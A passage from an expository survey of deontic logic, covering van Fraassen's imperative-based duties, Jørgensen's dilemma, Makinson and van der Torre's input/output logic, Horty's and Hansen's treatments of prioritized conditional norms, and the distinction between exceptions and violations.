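In *Values and the Heart's Command* (1973), van Fraassen instead derived duties from imperatives, such as "Fight or do civilian service!" and "Do not fight!". On his simplest account, a person ought to do whatever is necessary to obey some imperative in force. Conflicting imperatives then produce conflicting duties without explosion, because nobody has to obey both at once. This account does not give Smith a duty to do civilian service, since neither imperative requires it on its own.

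Van Fraassen therefore considered imperatives together. He used the largest sets of imperatives that a person can obey jointly, so that obeying any other imperative in force would mean disobeying one already in the set. OA is true if at least one of these sets requires A. Smith can obey both of his imperatives, and together they require civilian service, so he ought to do it. The rescuer has two such sets, one that includes "Save Anne!" and one that includes "Save Bob!". She therefore ought to save Anne and ought to save Bob, but has no duty to save both.

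If we replace "at least one of these sets" with "all of these sets", the rescuer's only duty is to save Anne or Bob, and dilemmas disappear. The two sides in the debate about dilemmas can thus agree on which imperatives are in force and how they conflict, and disagree only about how to derive duties from them.

Van Fraassen's account still does not make the argument about Smith valid. Suppose the imperatives in force are "Fight!" and "Do not fight!". Anyone who obeys the first fights, and therefore fights or does civilian service, so O(f or s) is true. The second imperative makes O(not f) true. But neither imperative requires civilian service, so Os is false. Goble reports that, for any finite list of premises, the same conclusions follow on van Fraassen's account as in P. Considering imperatives together changes which duties they create, but not which statements about duties follow from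 which others.

Horty's remedy is to assume that each premise corresponds to an imperative in force. The argument about Smith then succeeds, but we can no longer use conclusions as premises. From "Smith ought to fight" and "Smith ought not to fight", it follows that he ought to fight or burn down the barracks. If we add that conclusion to the premises, it counts as an imperative in its own right and, together with "Do not fight!", requires him to burn down the barracks.

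This restriction is serious because mathematicians and scientists constantly reuse conclusions as premises. It also means that we cannot assess the argument about Smith without knowing where its first premise, O(f or s), came from. If the law commands him to fight or do civilian service, it follows that he ought to do civilian service. If the law only commands him to fight, O(f or s) is still true, but the conclusion does not follow.

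## What changes when norms are treated as rules, not as true or false sentences?

Van Fraassen derived duties from imperatives, but an imperative such as "Save Anne!" is neither true nor false. This is a problem for all of deontic logic, because logicians usually define a valid inference as one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. By that definition, an imperative cannot be a premise or a conclusion. Yet it seems plainly valid to reason "Keep your promises. This is one of your promises. So keep it." The philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen pointed out this difficulty, now known as Jørgensen's dilemma, in 1937. Sievers (2016) notes that Alf Ross later named it after him.

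The dilemma applies to norms in general. People can obey a library's rule, break it or criticise it, but the rule isn't true or false. SDL and the dyadic logics nevertheless treat OA and O(B|A) as sentences with truth values. Makinson and van der Torre complain in *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2007) that deontic logicians often work as if nobody had ever distinguished norms from sentences that are true or false.

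They respond by distinguishing a norm from a statement about what the norms require. "Return books by Friday" is a norm. "According to the library's rules, this reader ought to return the book by Friday" is a normative proposition, and it is true or false depending on the rules and the facts. Logic then has the well-defined task of working out what a given set of norms requires in given circumstances.

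Reading norms as reports about a moral code arguably avoids the dilemma without solving it. Someone who reasons about a promise seems to end with an instruction to themselves, not a report. But the report contains what they wanted to know, and its truth does not depend on whether the code is good.

### Norms as pairs

In Makinson and van der Torre's input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), in which a is a condition and x is what ought to be the case when a holds. A code is a set of such pairs. An unconditional norm has a logical truth, T, as its condition. The simplest way to apply a code has three steps:

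1. Take the facts (the input) and everything that follows logically from them.
2. Collect x from every pair (a, x) whose condition is among these.
3. Add everything that follows logically from what you have collected.

The result, called the output, is what ought to be the case given the facts. Makinson and van der Torre compare logic to a "secretarial assistant" that prepares the input for the code of norms and unpacks the output.

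*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) emphasises that a pair behaves differently from an implication, although it looks like one. The implication "if the book is late, the reader pays a fine", together with "the reader pays no fine", entails that the book is not late. If the rule is a pair instead, the fact that the reader pays no fine does not trigger it, and the output contains only logical truths.

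The facts also do not automatically reappear in the output. In Åqvist's systems, the identity principle, O(A|A), implies that Smith ought to murder Jones, given that he does, but this does not follow when norms are treated as rules.

### Four operations

Makinson and van der Torre define four ways of applying a code, using five rules for deriving further pairs from the ones it contains.

| Rule | Form | Example |
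|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the input | From (a, x), infer (b, x) if b entails a. | Readers who lose a book must report it, so readers who lose a book on holiday must report it. |
| Weakening the output | From (a, x), infer (a, y) if x entails y. | Readers who lose a book must report it in writing, so they must report it. |
| Conjunction | From (a, x) and (a, y), infer (a, x and y). | Readers who lose a book must report it and must replace it, so they must do both. |
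| Reasoning by cases | From (a, x) and (b, x), infer (a or b, x). | Readers must report a lost book and must report a damaged one, so they must report a book that is lost or damaged. |
| Reuse of outputs | From (a, x) and (a and x, y), infer (a, y). | Readers who lose a book must report it, and those who lose and report one must fill in a form, so those who lose one must fill in a form. |

The three-step procedure, called simple-minded output, corresponds to the first three rules. The other operations add one or both of the remaining rules. To see the difference, suppose a library's code has three norms: report a lost book, report a damaged book, and fill in a form if you report a book. The librarian may know that a book is lost, or only that it is either lost or damaged.

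| Operation | Rules added | Output if the book is lost | Output if it is lost or damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded | none | report it | nothing |
| Basic | reasoning by cases | report it | report it |
| Reusable | reuse of outputs | report it and fill in the form | nothing |
| Basic reusable | both | report it and fill in the form | report it and fill in the form |

"Nothing" means nothing except logical truths. Simple-minded output fails in the last column because neither "the book is lost" nor "the book is damaged" follows from what the librarian knows.

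Among these rules, weakening the output is a form of inheritance, and reusing outputs is a form of deontic detachment. All four operations also use factual detachment, because they produce output by applying norms to facts. The operations that reuse outputs therefore combine the two kinds of detachment that together led to a contradiction in SDL.

### Removing norms that clash with the facts

Chisholm's first three sentences become the pairs (T, g), (g, t) and (not g, not t), where g is "he goes" and t is "he tells them". C4 is not a norm, so "not g" becomes the input. Simple-minded output then contains g and "not t", so he ought to go without telling them. Reusable output is worse because the g that C1 yields goes back in as an input alongside "not g". Both C2 and C3 then apply, and the output contains t and "not t", from which everything follows.

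One could drop the rule of strengthening the input, which extends C1 to the case where the man stays at home. Makinson and van der Torre consider this too drastic, because many duties should still hold when new facts are added. *Rational Monotony in I/O Logic* replaces the rule with a weaker one based on rational monotony, the principle that doing something permitted leaves your other duties in place.

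*Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001) keeps the rule but removes norms from the code. We look for the maximal subsets of the code whose output is consistent with the facts. A subset is maximal if putting back any of the missing norms would make the output inconsistent with the facts. For Chisholm's set, the steps are:

1. Every subset that includes C1 outputs g, which contradicts the fact that he does not go. C1 therefore has to be removed.
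2. C2 and C3 can both stay. C2 does not apply, because he does not go. C3 applies and outputs not t.
3. The only maximal subset is therefore C2 and C3, and the man ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming.

If we leave C4 out of the input, we can keep all three norms. C1 then outputs g, and reusing g as input gives t, so he ought to go and tell them. In their chapter of the handbook edited by Gabbay and colleagues, Parent and van der Torre describe this as allowing both kinds of detachment but giving priority to factual detachment when they conflict.

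The method also works for repeated breaches. Suppose you ought to keep your promise, ought to apologise if you break it, and ought to be ashamed if you break it and do not apologise. If you have broken it and will not apologise, only the third norm remains, so you ought to be ashamed.

Forrester's puzzle is less straightforward. Given that Smith murders Jones, we remove the ban on murder to prevent a contradiction, and the output is that he murders gently. But all four operations let us weaken the output, and a gentle murder is a murder, so the output still includes murdering Jones, which is the conclusion that made the puzzle disturbing.

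### Which facts should count?

The method can test whether the output is consistent with the facts or only whether it is internally consistent. Makinson and van der Torre illustrate the difference with a version of Prakken and Sergot's cottage. The rules are that there must be neither a fence nor a dog, and that if there is a dog, there must be a warning sign. There is a dog, so the output is that there should be no fence, no dog and a sign. These requirements are consistent with each other but not with the presence of the dog.

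Makinson and van der Torre suggest removing the first norm if the dog's presence is unalterable, and perhaps keeping it if someone could take the dog away. How to apply the code then depends on whether the facts are treated as settled. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) follows Hansson in treating them as settled, so it tests for consistency with them.

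Testing whether norms are consistent with the facts can remove norms that nobody has violated. Parent and van der Torre discuss the instruction "if the light is on, turn it off" in *Detachment in Normative Systems* (2017). If we write this as the pair (on, not on), the output contradicts the condition, so the test removes the norm whenever it applies. They avoid this by using separate sentences for whether the light is on now and whether it is on at the next moment.

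For conflicts between norms, the usual choice is to test only whether the output is consistent. This would not be enough for Chisholm's set. Simple-minded output gives g and not t, which are consistent with each other, so we would remove nothing and the man would still have a duty to turn up unannounced.

### Combining the surviving norms

In the rescuer's case, the norms are (T, "she saves Anne") and (T, "she saves Bob"), and the output must be consistent with the fact that she cannot save both. Each norm meets this requirement alone, but the two together do not, so there are two maximal subsets. As with van Fraassen's imperatives, we can combine their outputs cautiously or boldly. The cautious option keeps only what every maximal subset outputs, which is a duty to save Anne or Bob. The bold option keeps whatever at least one maximal subset outputs, which gives her a duty to save each twin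 but no duty to save both.

The main difference from van Fraassen's account is that the norms can be conditional. In Chisholm's case, the cautious and bold outputs are the same because only one subset remains.

The cautious way helps the rescuer because saving either twin is better than saving neither. It doesn't help the reader whose promise requires keeping a book that the library wants back. The two norms directly contradict each other, so the cautious output is only that the reader should either return the book by Friday or not. The bold output includes both duties, so the reader still has to choose. To get a single answer, we would need to rank the norms by priority.

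### Does the wording of a code matter?

Makinson and van der Torre raise several doubts about their own method. One is that equivalent codes can have different outputs. Suppose the cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but must have both a fence and a sign if there is a dog, and suppose there is a dog.

| Wording of the ban | Maximal subsets | Output of each |
|---|---|---|
| "No fence and no dog" as one norm | the norm about having a dog | a fence and a sign |
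| "No fence" and "no dog" as two norms | the ban on fences; the norm about having a dog | no fence; a fence and a sign |

The owner knows what to do if there is one norm, but if there are two, the ban on fences still applies once the dog arrives and conflicts with the duty to put up a fence.

However, splitting norms sometimes gives a better result. If the only rule is "no fence and no dog", getting a dog removes the whole rule, so the owner may build a fence too. If we split the rule, the ban on fences stays. One could split every norm into its smallest parts before applying the code, but Makinson and van der Torre say this "looks suspiciously like hacking", and splitting would create the conflict in the table.

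Perhaps wording should matter, since drafters who put two requirements in one clause may have meant that either both apply or neither does. This presumption is reasonable for a carefully drafted statute but less convincing for a moral code, where nobody has decided whether the duty to be kind and honest is one duty or two.

Adding a norm that already follows from the code can also change the bold output. This difficulty led Horty to stop treating conclusions as premises. Input/output logic can at least explain the restriction. If Smith has orders to fight, "Smith ought to fight or burn down the barracks" is a true statement about his orders, but it is not itself an order anyone gave him.

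### Keeping violated duties in view

A different objection is that violated duties disappear. Once C1 is removed, the output no longer includes a duty to go, so it doesn't show that the man is doing anything wrong. Won's firefighter still has a duty to go after missing the last train, and the output should include that duty. Parent and van der Torre's desirable properties for a method of reasoning with norms include violation detection, which requires a duty to remain in force when someone breaches it.

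One reply is to apply the code twice, since C1 is still in the original code. We first apply it without removing any norms. Simple-minded output then includes g, which we can compare with the facts to identify the violation. We then remove C1 and apply the code again to find out what the man should do now. This works, but no single output both records the violation and contains the right advice.

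*Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre 2023) studies sixteen input/output logics, eight of which build a consistency check into the rules. In these eight, duties combine only if the check allows it, so no norms need to be removed from the code. All sixteen logics allow us to strengthen the input, so the man who stays at home still has a duty to go. If the check takes the facts into account, this duty does not combine with his duty not to tell, because he cannot both go and stay at home. We can then still recognise his breach while avoiding the pragmatic oddity.

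The drawback comes from weakening the output, a rule that four of the eight logics keep. In those four, a conflict still makes everything obligatory, by the same argument used to derive the rescuer's duty to burn down the boathouse. The other four drop the rule, which prevents this result and also stops a duty to murder gently from implying a duty to murder. However, a duty to report a lost book in writing then no longer implies a duty to report it.

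### Permission

Like SDL, input/output logic can define permission as the absence of a prohibition. In this sense, x is negatively permitted if the code does not output not-x. But input/output logic can also represent a code's explicit permissions as a second set of pairs. To find out what they imply, we add one permission at a time to the obligations, as if it were an obligation too. Everything the code then outputs is positively permitted.

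We add only one permission at a time because permissions do not generally combine. For example, a reader who may borrow either of two rare atlases might not be allowed to borrow both. The definition also allows for the undecided cases that SDL leaves out, since an act that a code does not address is negatively permitted but not positively permitted.

Explicit permissions can also protect other acts. If readers have a right to borrow books, a rule against entering the library would make that right useless, so their permission to borrow protects their permission to enter. In the 2003 version of their overview, Makinson and van der Torre suggest that this kind of permission is useful to legislators, who need to know which new prohibitions would conflict with what they have already allowed. Citizens more often need to know whether an existing permission covers what they want to do.

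Olszewski and colleagues use positive permissions to define obligations with exceptions. Something is obligatory if it follows from the code's obligations and no positive permission allows the opposite. If the library explicitly allows readers to keep their books until Monday after a storm, they have no duty to return them on Friday, and we do not need to rank obligations. The permission also explains why the duty does not hold, which is helpful because input/output logic, unlike SDL, has no possible worlds to use as counterexamples. But this definition does not resolve the rescuer's dilemma, because nobody has given her permission to let either twin drown.

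## How can priorities decide between competing duties?

The rescuer has no reason to prefer one twin to the other, but most competing duties differ in importance. The British philosopher W. D. Ross built a theory of ethics around such cases in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you come across the victims of a serious accident. You have a *prima facie* duty to keep the promise and another to help the victims. A *prima facie* duty holds unless something outweighs it. Your duty proper, which is what you ought to do all things considered, is to help.

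Ross thought the promise still matters after you decide to help, so you should feel some compunction about breaking it and make it up to your friend. He also denied that there is a general ranking of duties. Promises usually weigh heavily, but their weight depends on the case, and deciding which duty comes first takes judgment.

Logicians have mostly assumed a ranking of duties and asked how to apply it. Hansen (2007), in *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, traces the idea of settling conflicts by priority back at least to Ross, but finds the exact mechanism hard to specify, particularly when duties are conditional.

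### Duties as default rules

Horty's mechanism, which he set out most fully in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), treats *prima facie* duties as default rules. A default rule lets you draw a conclusion from a condition unless something prevents it. For example, if you know that an animal is a dog, you may conclude that it barks, unless you learn that it is a Basenji. Similarly, the fact that you promised to meet someone supports the conclusion that you meet them.

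A scenario is a set of rules that a person might accept. Relative to a scenario, a rule can have three properties:

- It is *triggered* if its condition follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the accepted rules.
- It is *conflicted* if the opposite of its conclusion follows from them.
- It is *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that, given the facts, contradicts its own.

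A rule is binding if it is triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it. Horty adds a condition to exclude rules that trigger only themselves. You ought to do whatever follows from a stable scenario.

In Ross's example, the facts are that you made the promise, that there has been an accident, and that you cannot both meet your friend and help. The rule about helping has priority. There are four scenarios to test:

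| Accepted rules | Binding rules | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | Helping. The promise is defeated. | no |
| the promise | None. Helping is conflicted and the promise is defeated. | no |
| helping | Helping. The promise is conflicted and defeated. | yes |
| both | None. You cannot do both, so both rules are conflicted. | no |

You therefore ought to help. The rule about promises is still triggered in the stable scenario, so you still have a reason to meet your friend, as Ross thought. We can also add a rule that anyone who breaks a promise should apologise. Helping means missing the meeting, which triggers this rule, so the only stable scenario now contains both helping and apologising. The duty to keep the promise is defeated, so it cannot combine with the duty to apologise to produce the pragmatic oddity.

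### When no priority settles the conflict

If neither rule in Ross's example has priority, there are two stable scenarios, one in which you meet your friend and one in which you help. Horty considers two ways of deriving duties from them, which correspond to the bold and cautious options in input/output logic. On the conflict reading, which extends van Fraassen's account to conditional duties, one stable scenario is enough to create a duty, so you ought to meet your friend and you ought to help. On the disjunctive reading, a duty must follow from every stable scenario, so your only duty is to meet your friend or help.

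The two readings differ on the duties of Euthyphro, who prosecutes his own father for murder in Plato's dialogue. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, give him a duty to prosecute and a duty not to dishonour his father, and assume that prosecuting a parent dishonours that parent. On the conflict reading, he has both duties and will violate one whatever he does. On the disjunctive reading, he ought either to prosecute or to avoid dishonouring his father, and doing either is enough. He does wrong only if he drops the case and dishonours his father in some other way.

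Piazza and Sabatini adopt the conflict reading because they think the cautious alternative excludes viable obligations too early. Hansen's main definitions use the disjunctive reading, under which nobody has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, unless the situation is impossible. The disjunctive reading seems better for someone who has to act now, since they can do everything it requires. The conflict reading is more useful afterwards, when Euthyphro wants to know whether he owes his father an apology.

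An incomplete ranking can still settle a conflict. Hansen imagines that your mother asks you to buy cucumbers or spinach, your father wants no cucumbers, and your sister wants no spinach. Your mother and sister both take priority over your father, but neither takes priority over the other. For unconditional requests like these, Hansen uses a method that the computer scientist Gerhard Brewka developed for default reasoning. We consider every complete ranking that fits the incomplete one. In each, we work down from the top and accept any request that is compatible with those already accepted. You should buy cucumbers and no spinach whether your mother or your sister comes first.

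### The order puzzle

Conditional duties are harder to rank because obeying one may trigger another. Horty's order puzzle concerns Corporal O'Reilly, who has three superior officers. In ascending order of rank, their orders are:

- **The Captain**, who dislikes the cold, orders him to turn the heat on during the winter.
- **The Major**, who wants to save energy, orders him to keep the window shut during the winter.
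- **The Colonel**, who dislikes being too warm, orders him to open the window whenever the heat is on.

In winter, O'Reilly can obey any two of these orders but not all three. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) compares three procedures, and under each one he disobeys a different order.

The greedy procedure repeatedly applies the highest-ranking order that is triggered and compatible with what O'Reilly is already to do:

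1. The Colonel's order is not triggered, because nothing yet requires the heat to be on. The Major's order comes next, so O'Reilly is to keep the window shut.
2. The Captain's order is compatible with this, so he is to turn the heat on.
3. This triggers the Colonel's order, but it is too late to apply it because he is already to keep the window shut.

In Horty's theory, we guess a scenario and test whether it is stable. Suppose O'Reilly accepts the Captain's and the Colonel's orders. He must then turn the heat on, so all three orders are triggered. The Colonel's order defeats the Major's, and nothing defeats or conflicts with the other two. The scenario is therefore stable, and O'Reilly should turn the heat on and open the window. The greedy answer fails the test because turning the heat on triggers the Colonel's order, which then defeats the Major's.

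Hansen's own proposal starts from the observation that people can obey a conditional order without doing what it describes. If you ask a friend to visit you should they come to Luxembourg next month, they do nothing wrong by staying at home. Hansen therefore works down the ranking and keeps as many orders as the agent can obey together, whether or not they are triggered yet:

1. Keep the Colonel's order.
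2. Keep the Major's order too, because O'Reilly can obey both by leaving the heat off and the window shut.
3. Drop the Captain's order, because he cannot obey all three.
4. Apply the two remaining orders to the facts. Only the Major's is triggered, so O'Reilly ought to keep the window shut and has no duty to turn the heat on.

| Procedure | Heat | Window | Order not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
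| Greedy | on | shut | the Colonel's |
| Horty | on | open | the Major's |
| Hansen | no duty to turn it on | shut | the Captain's |

Liao and colleagues explain the difference between the first two answers by treating each as an argument and comparing the arguments' strengths. The orders have strengths 1, 2 and 3 from the Captain up. The argument for opening the window has two links: it is winter, so the heat should be on (strength 1), and the heat should be on, so the window should be open (strength 3). The argument for keeping it shut has one link, of strength 2. If an argument is as strong as its weakest link, the window should stay shut, which is the greedy procedure's answer. If only the last link counts, the window should be open, which is Horty's answer. They prove that, for complete rankings, the weakest-link rule always matches the greedy procedure and the last-link rule always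 matches Horty's. To reproduce Hansen's answer, they have to reject any argument that uses a norm outside the set that the agent can obey.

The greedy answer is the least plausible, since O'Reilly disobeys his most senior officer to satisfy two junior ones. The dispute between Horty and Hansen is more evenly balanced.

### Should O'Reilly open the window?

Horty imagines that O'Reilly will face a court martial if he disobeys an order, unless obeying it would have meant disobeying an officer of equal or higher rank. If he turns the heat on and opens the window, he disobeys only the Major, and his excuse is that keeping the window shut would have meant disobeying the Colonel.

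Hansen accepts the test but disputes how Horty applies it. At the start, with the heat off, O'Reilly can obey the Major without disobeying anyone who outranks the Major. The conflict arises only if he follows the Captain. On Hansen's view, O'Reilly is excused from any order that would force him to violate a higher one, so he should disregard the Captain.

Hansen also objects that, on Horty's approach, a junior officer can cancel a senior officer's order. If the Captain had said nothing, O'Reilly would have had to keep the window shut, but the Captain's order, which ranks lowest, removes that duty. Respecting the ranking would seem to require that the Major's order stay in force whatever the Captain adds.

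Hansen supports this with an example that has the same structure. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink. Your best friend asks you to drive if you go to a party. An acquaintance asks you to have a drink if you go. Your mother's wishes matter most and the acquaintance's least. If you go to the party, you should clearly drive and refuse the drink. Horty's procedure has you drink and leave your friend without a driver, and the greedy procedure has you drink and drive.

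The example is convincing, but perhaps only because a mother who gives this instruction usually means to ban drinking and driving together, which you could obey just as well by staying sober. Hansen suggests asking whether preventing the condition would count as carrying out the order. If the Colonel would be satisfied with a cold room and a shut window, we could represent the order as "do not have the heat on with the window shut". All the procedures then give Hansen's answer. Liao and colleagues exclude such interpretations on principle, because a procedure for applying norms should use only norms that someone has explicitly given.

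Other cases favour Horty. Suppose employees have three duties, in descending order of importance: to leave the building if the fire alarm rings, to stay at their desks during working hours, and to test the alarm on Monday mornings. Hansen's procedure drops the duty to test the alarm, because testing it would force people to leave their desks. A sensible employee would test it and leave, assuming that whoever wrote the desk rule never meant it to apply during an alarm.

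Hansen discusses this kind of reasoning using the example of a factory where a sign from the director tells workers to press a red button if a light flashes. The foreman tells a trainee never to press it, and a colleague suggests making the light flash for fun. The trainee could decide that the foreman's ban must make an exception for the director's sign, and so feel free to make the light flash. Hansen thinks the trainee would probably lose the job. The difference between the factory and the office seems to depend on whether the middle-ranking rule already contains an exception, which a ranking does not show.

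Some sets of rules have no stable scenario in Horty's theory, a further difficulty that does not depend on intuitions about orders. In another of Hansen's examples, your doctor tells you to wear a scarf if you go out, your friends tell you to go out without one, and your aunt asks you to write her a letter, again in descending order of priority. If you accept your friends' request, you go out, which triggers the doctor's order and defeats the request. But if you reject the request, you have no reason to go out, so nothing defeats the request and you should have accepted it. Since no scenario is stable, the theory gives no sensible answer even about the letter. Hansen's procedure keeps the doctor's order, drops the friends' request and requires you to write to your aunt, which is clearly better.

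However, in most versions of the logic, Hansen's procedure gives O'Reilly no duty to leave the heat off. Hansen also suggests defining an act as permitted only if it is compatible with obeying some preferred set of orders, and turning the heat on is not. Under this definition, turning the heat on is neither permitted nor forbidden. Hansen allows such gaps and gives up the traditional definition of permission as the absence of a prohibition.

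### Where priorities come from

Military rank determines which of O'Reilly's duties takes priority, but in other settings someone has to work out the priorities. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) list three common sources of priority, all familiar to lawyers: the more specific norm prevails, the more recent one does, or the one from the higher authority does.

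Olson and colleagues' own calculus relies on dates. Suppose your sister told you weeks ago not to help her cook, and has just asked you to help with the vegetables. Her latest request creates an exception to the earlier ban, so you should help with the vegetables but not with anything else. If she had asked for help first and banned all help later, the ban would have cancelled the request. This is a sensible way to track one person's changing wishes, but it would be less suitable for legislation, where a general statute often leaves an earlier, more specific one in force.

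They also argue that some apparent cases of specificity involve no conflict. If someone tells you that you must cook on Monday and that helping to cook is optional, the two statements are compatible, and the second does not override part of the first. Under inheritance, a specific duty implies a more general one, but not the reverse. A duty to cook therefore does not imply a duty to help someone cook, since you could also fulfil it by cooking alone.

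In an example by Prakken and Sergot, you must not kill a certain man, and you must not offer him a cigarette, but if you kill him you must offer him one first. They hold that someone who is going to kill him ought to offer the cigarette, because the third rule is more specific than the second. Hansen's procedure gives this result only if we rank the third rule above the second. Hansen does not think this is a defect, because specificity is only one legal principle among several and does not apply to every set of norms, particularly when the norms come from different sources.

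These principles can also conflict with each other. Imagine that an old city ordinance requires a library to keep its loan records for a year, while a newer library rule requires staff to delete them after a month. Date favours deletion and authority favours keeping the records. Horty deals with such cases by letting default rules have conclusions about priority. We add three rules:

1. A later rule has priority over an earlier one.
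2. A rule from a higher authority has priority over one from a lower authority.
3. The principle about authority has priority over the principle about dates.

The third rule gives the ordinance priority, so the second rule defeats the first and the staff should keep the records. A stable scenario must now contain exactly the rules that are binding under the priorities that the scenario itself implies. A fourth rule could oppose the third. If nothing decides between them, there are again two stable scenarios, and we must again choose between the conflict and disjunctive readings.

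### Context and accumulated weight

Rules about priority partly answer the objection that a duty's importance depends on context. Hansen mentions that an officer in the field may be entitled to override a superior when circumstances change unexpectedly. A fixed priority order cannot express this, but a default rule can, by giving the officer priority in an emergency. Someone must still have anticipated the emergency, however, and Ross argued that people can recognise the weightier duty in situations for which nobody has written a rule.

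Context can also remove a duty altogether. Piazza and Sabatini recall Plato's example of a person who borrows a weapon from a friend who then goes mad. It would be wrong to give the weapon back. The duty to return it may be outweighed, in which case the borrower should give it back when the friend recovers, or it may no longer exist. A ranking does not distinguish between these two explanations. Horty extends the theory with rules that exclude other rules from consideration, so that it can represent the second explanation separately.

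Priorities deal less well with the combined weight of several duties. Ross compared actions by their overall balance of *prima facie* rightness and wrongness, so several minor duties could together outweigh a major one. Horty's definition of defeat, however, compares rules only in pairs. If your promise to a friend outranks each of five small favours you owe other people, it defeats all five, even if keeping it means neglecting them all. Hansen's procedure gives the same result because it accepts the promise before considering any of the favours.

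We could add a high-priority rule for when all five favours are at stake, but we would need a separate rule for every combination that matters. Numerical weights would be simpler because we could add them up, but we would have to say how many favours a promise is worth, and that question may not have an answer. If two minor duties overlap heavily, adding their weights may also count the same consideration twice.

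### Proof systems

Testing every scenario is impractical for more than a few rules, since ten rules already give 1,024 scenarios. A proof system can derive a particular duty without listing them all. *Reasoning About Prescription and Description Using Prioritized Default Rules* (Cassano, Areces and Castro, 2018) adds default rules and priorities to SDL. Piazza and Sabatini instead do without the operator O. They treat norms as rules of inference, as input/output logic does, and label each conclusion as a fact, an obligation or a permission.

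A default conclusion is hard to prove because it depends on what cannot be derived as well as on what can. In ordinary logic, a correct proof stays correct whatever else we learn, but a default proof that Fido barks has to stop working when we learn that Fido is a Basenji, a breed that usually doesn't bark.

Piazza and Sabatini solve this by attaching two lists to each line of a derivation, one of conditions that must follow from the assumptions and one of constraints that must not. Applying a norm adds entries to these lists. A derivation is a proof only if every line passes its checks, and otherwise they call it a "paraproof". They show that an obligation has a proof exactly when it belongs to at least one of the maximal sets of conclusions that the norms allow, which corresponds to the conflict reading.

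In one version of Chisholm's puzzle, a manager ought to review a budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval, and if she does not, she ought not to submit it. One way to handle a breach of the first duty is to require obligations to be compatible with the facts. Given that she does not review the budget, we can then prove that she ought not to submit it. We can prove that she ought to review it only when we assume nothing about what she does. A derivation that combines the two, concluding that she ought to review the budget and not submit it, is a paraproof.

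This gives the right advice but meets only some of the requirements for a solution. The rule about submitting applies only if she actually reviews the budget, so we cannot derive that ideally she ought to review it and submit it. The calculus does allow rules that apply when something ought to be the case, so another formulation could give us this conclusion.

They treat Forrester's case in the same way. Given that someone kills, we can prove that that person ought to kill gently, but we can prove the ban on killing only without that fact. However, the example uses unrelated letters for killing and killing gently, and it includes no premise that a gentle killing is a killing. Forrester's argument used that premise, together with inheritance, to derive a duty to murder, so the example avoids the hardest part of the puzzle.

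Requiring obligations to be compatible with the facts also makes violations hard to recognise, as it did in input/output logic. In Piazza and Sabatini's parking example, drivers ought not to double-park, and anyone who double-parks when they ought not to must pay a fine. To prove that a driver owes the fine, we need the ban to remain in force while the driver is breaking it, so here they leave out the constraint they used for the manager. But then nothing prevents the ban and the fine from combining into a duty to park properly and pay, which is the pragmatic oddity again.

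The calculus handles specificity without ranking norms. Suppose you ought not to kill your dog Fido, but ought to kill him if he is attacking a child. Piazza and Sabatini add the attack to the constraints on the rule against killing him, so the rule no longer applies once the attack begins. This makes the exception easy to see, but whoever adds a more specific norm must find and edit every general norm it limits.

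Piazza and Sabatini use the same device for a version of Prakken and Sergot's cottage example that adds the rule that an owner with a dog ought to have a white fence. Having a dog is a constraint on the ban on fences, so the ban does not apply to dog owners. An owner without a dog who puts up a fence breaks the ban and has a duty to make the fence white. The two cases differ in the proofs only because Piazza and Sabatini listed the dog, but not the fence, as a constraint on the ban.

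## How can a logic tell an exception from a violation?

Piazza and Sabatini adapted their cottage rules from an example that Prakken and Sergot designed to show why a logic must tell exceptions from violations. The original has three rules:

- **The ban:** there must be no fence.
- **The colour rule:** if there is a fence, it must be white.
- **The seaside rule:** if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

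The seaside rule is an exception to the ban, so an owner by the sea who puts up a fence has done nothing wrong. The colour rule is a CTD obligation for people who have broken the ban. An inland owner with a white fence obeys the colour rule but still breaks the ban and must pay any fine for doing so. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) includes the example among its puzzles for testing deontic logics because it combines CTD obligations and exceptions, both of which SDL handles badly.

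### When the more specific rule wins

Letting the more specific rule prevail works for the seaside rule, which has a condition, while the ban has none. But the colour rule also has a condition, and it also seems to contradict the ban, since a white fence is a fence. If the more specific rule always prevails, the colour rule overrides the ban whenever there is a fence. The ban then applies only to people who have no fence, so nobody ever violates it or owes the fine.

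Prakken and Sergot used the example to criticize proposals by McCarty and by Ryu and Lee, in which deriving the CTD duty blocks the derivation of the primary one. This keeps the set of duties consistent, but it treats a broken rule as one that does not apply. Input/output logic loses the firefighter's duty in much the same way when it removes norms that conflict with the facts.

Van der Torre and Tan (1995) named the two cases in *Cancelling and overshadowing*. A rule that makes an exception can *cancel* a duty, as the seaside rule cancels the ban. A violation only *overshadows* a duty, which remains in force but no longer determines what the person should do next.

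To represent both, van der Torre and Tan (2013), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, rank possible worlds in two ways, by how normal they are and by how good they are. In their variant of the example, a cottage next to a cliff must have a fence, and each rule changes the rankings as someone adds it to the code:

1. At first, all worlds are equally normal and equally good. The ban ranks worlds without a fence above worlds with one.
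2. The cliff rule conflicts with this ranking, because the best worlds with a cliff have no fence. All worlds with a cliff therefore become less normal, and among them those with a fence now rank higher.
3. The colour rule ranks white fences above other fences. This is compatible with the ban, so no further worlds become less normal.

The ban on fences concerns only the most normal worlds, which have no cliff. It therefore does not apply to a fence beside a cliff, which is abnormal but ideal. An owner who puts up a white fence elsewhere has broken the ban, and that situation is normal but less than ideal.

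Sometimes we know that there is a fence but not whether an exception applies. Van der Torre and Tan count the fence as a violation unless a more specific duty overrides the ban. They argue that criminals should have few opportunities to excuse themselves by calling their conduct exceptional. This way of assigning the burden of proof is reasonable for fences, but different areas of law may assign it differently.

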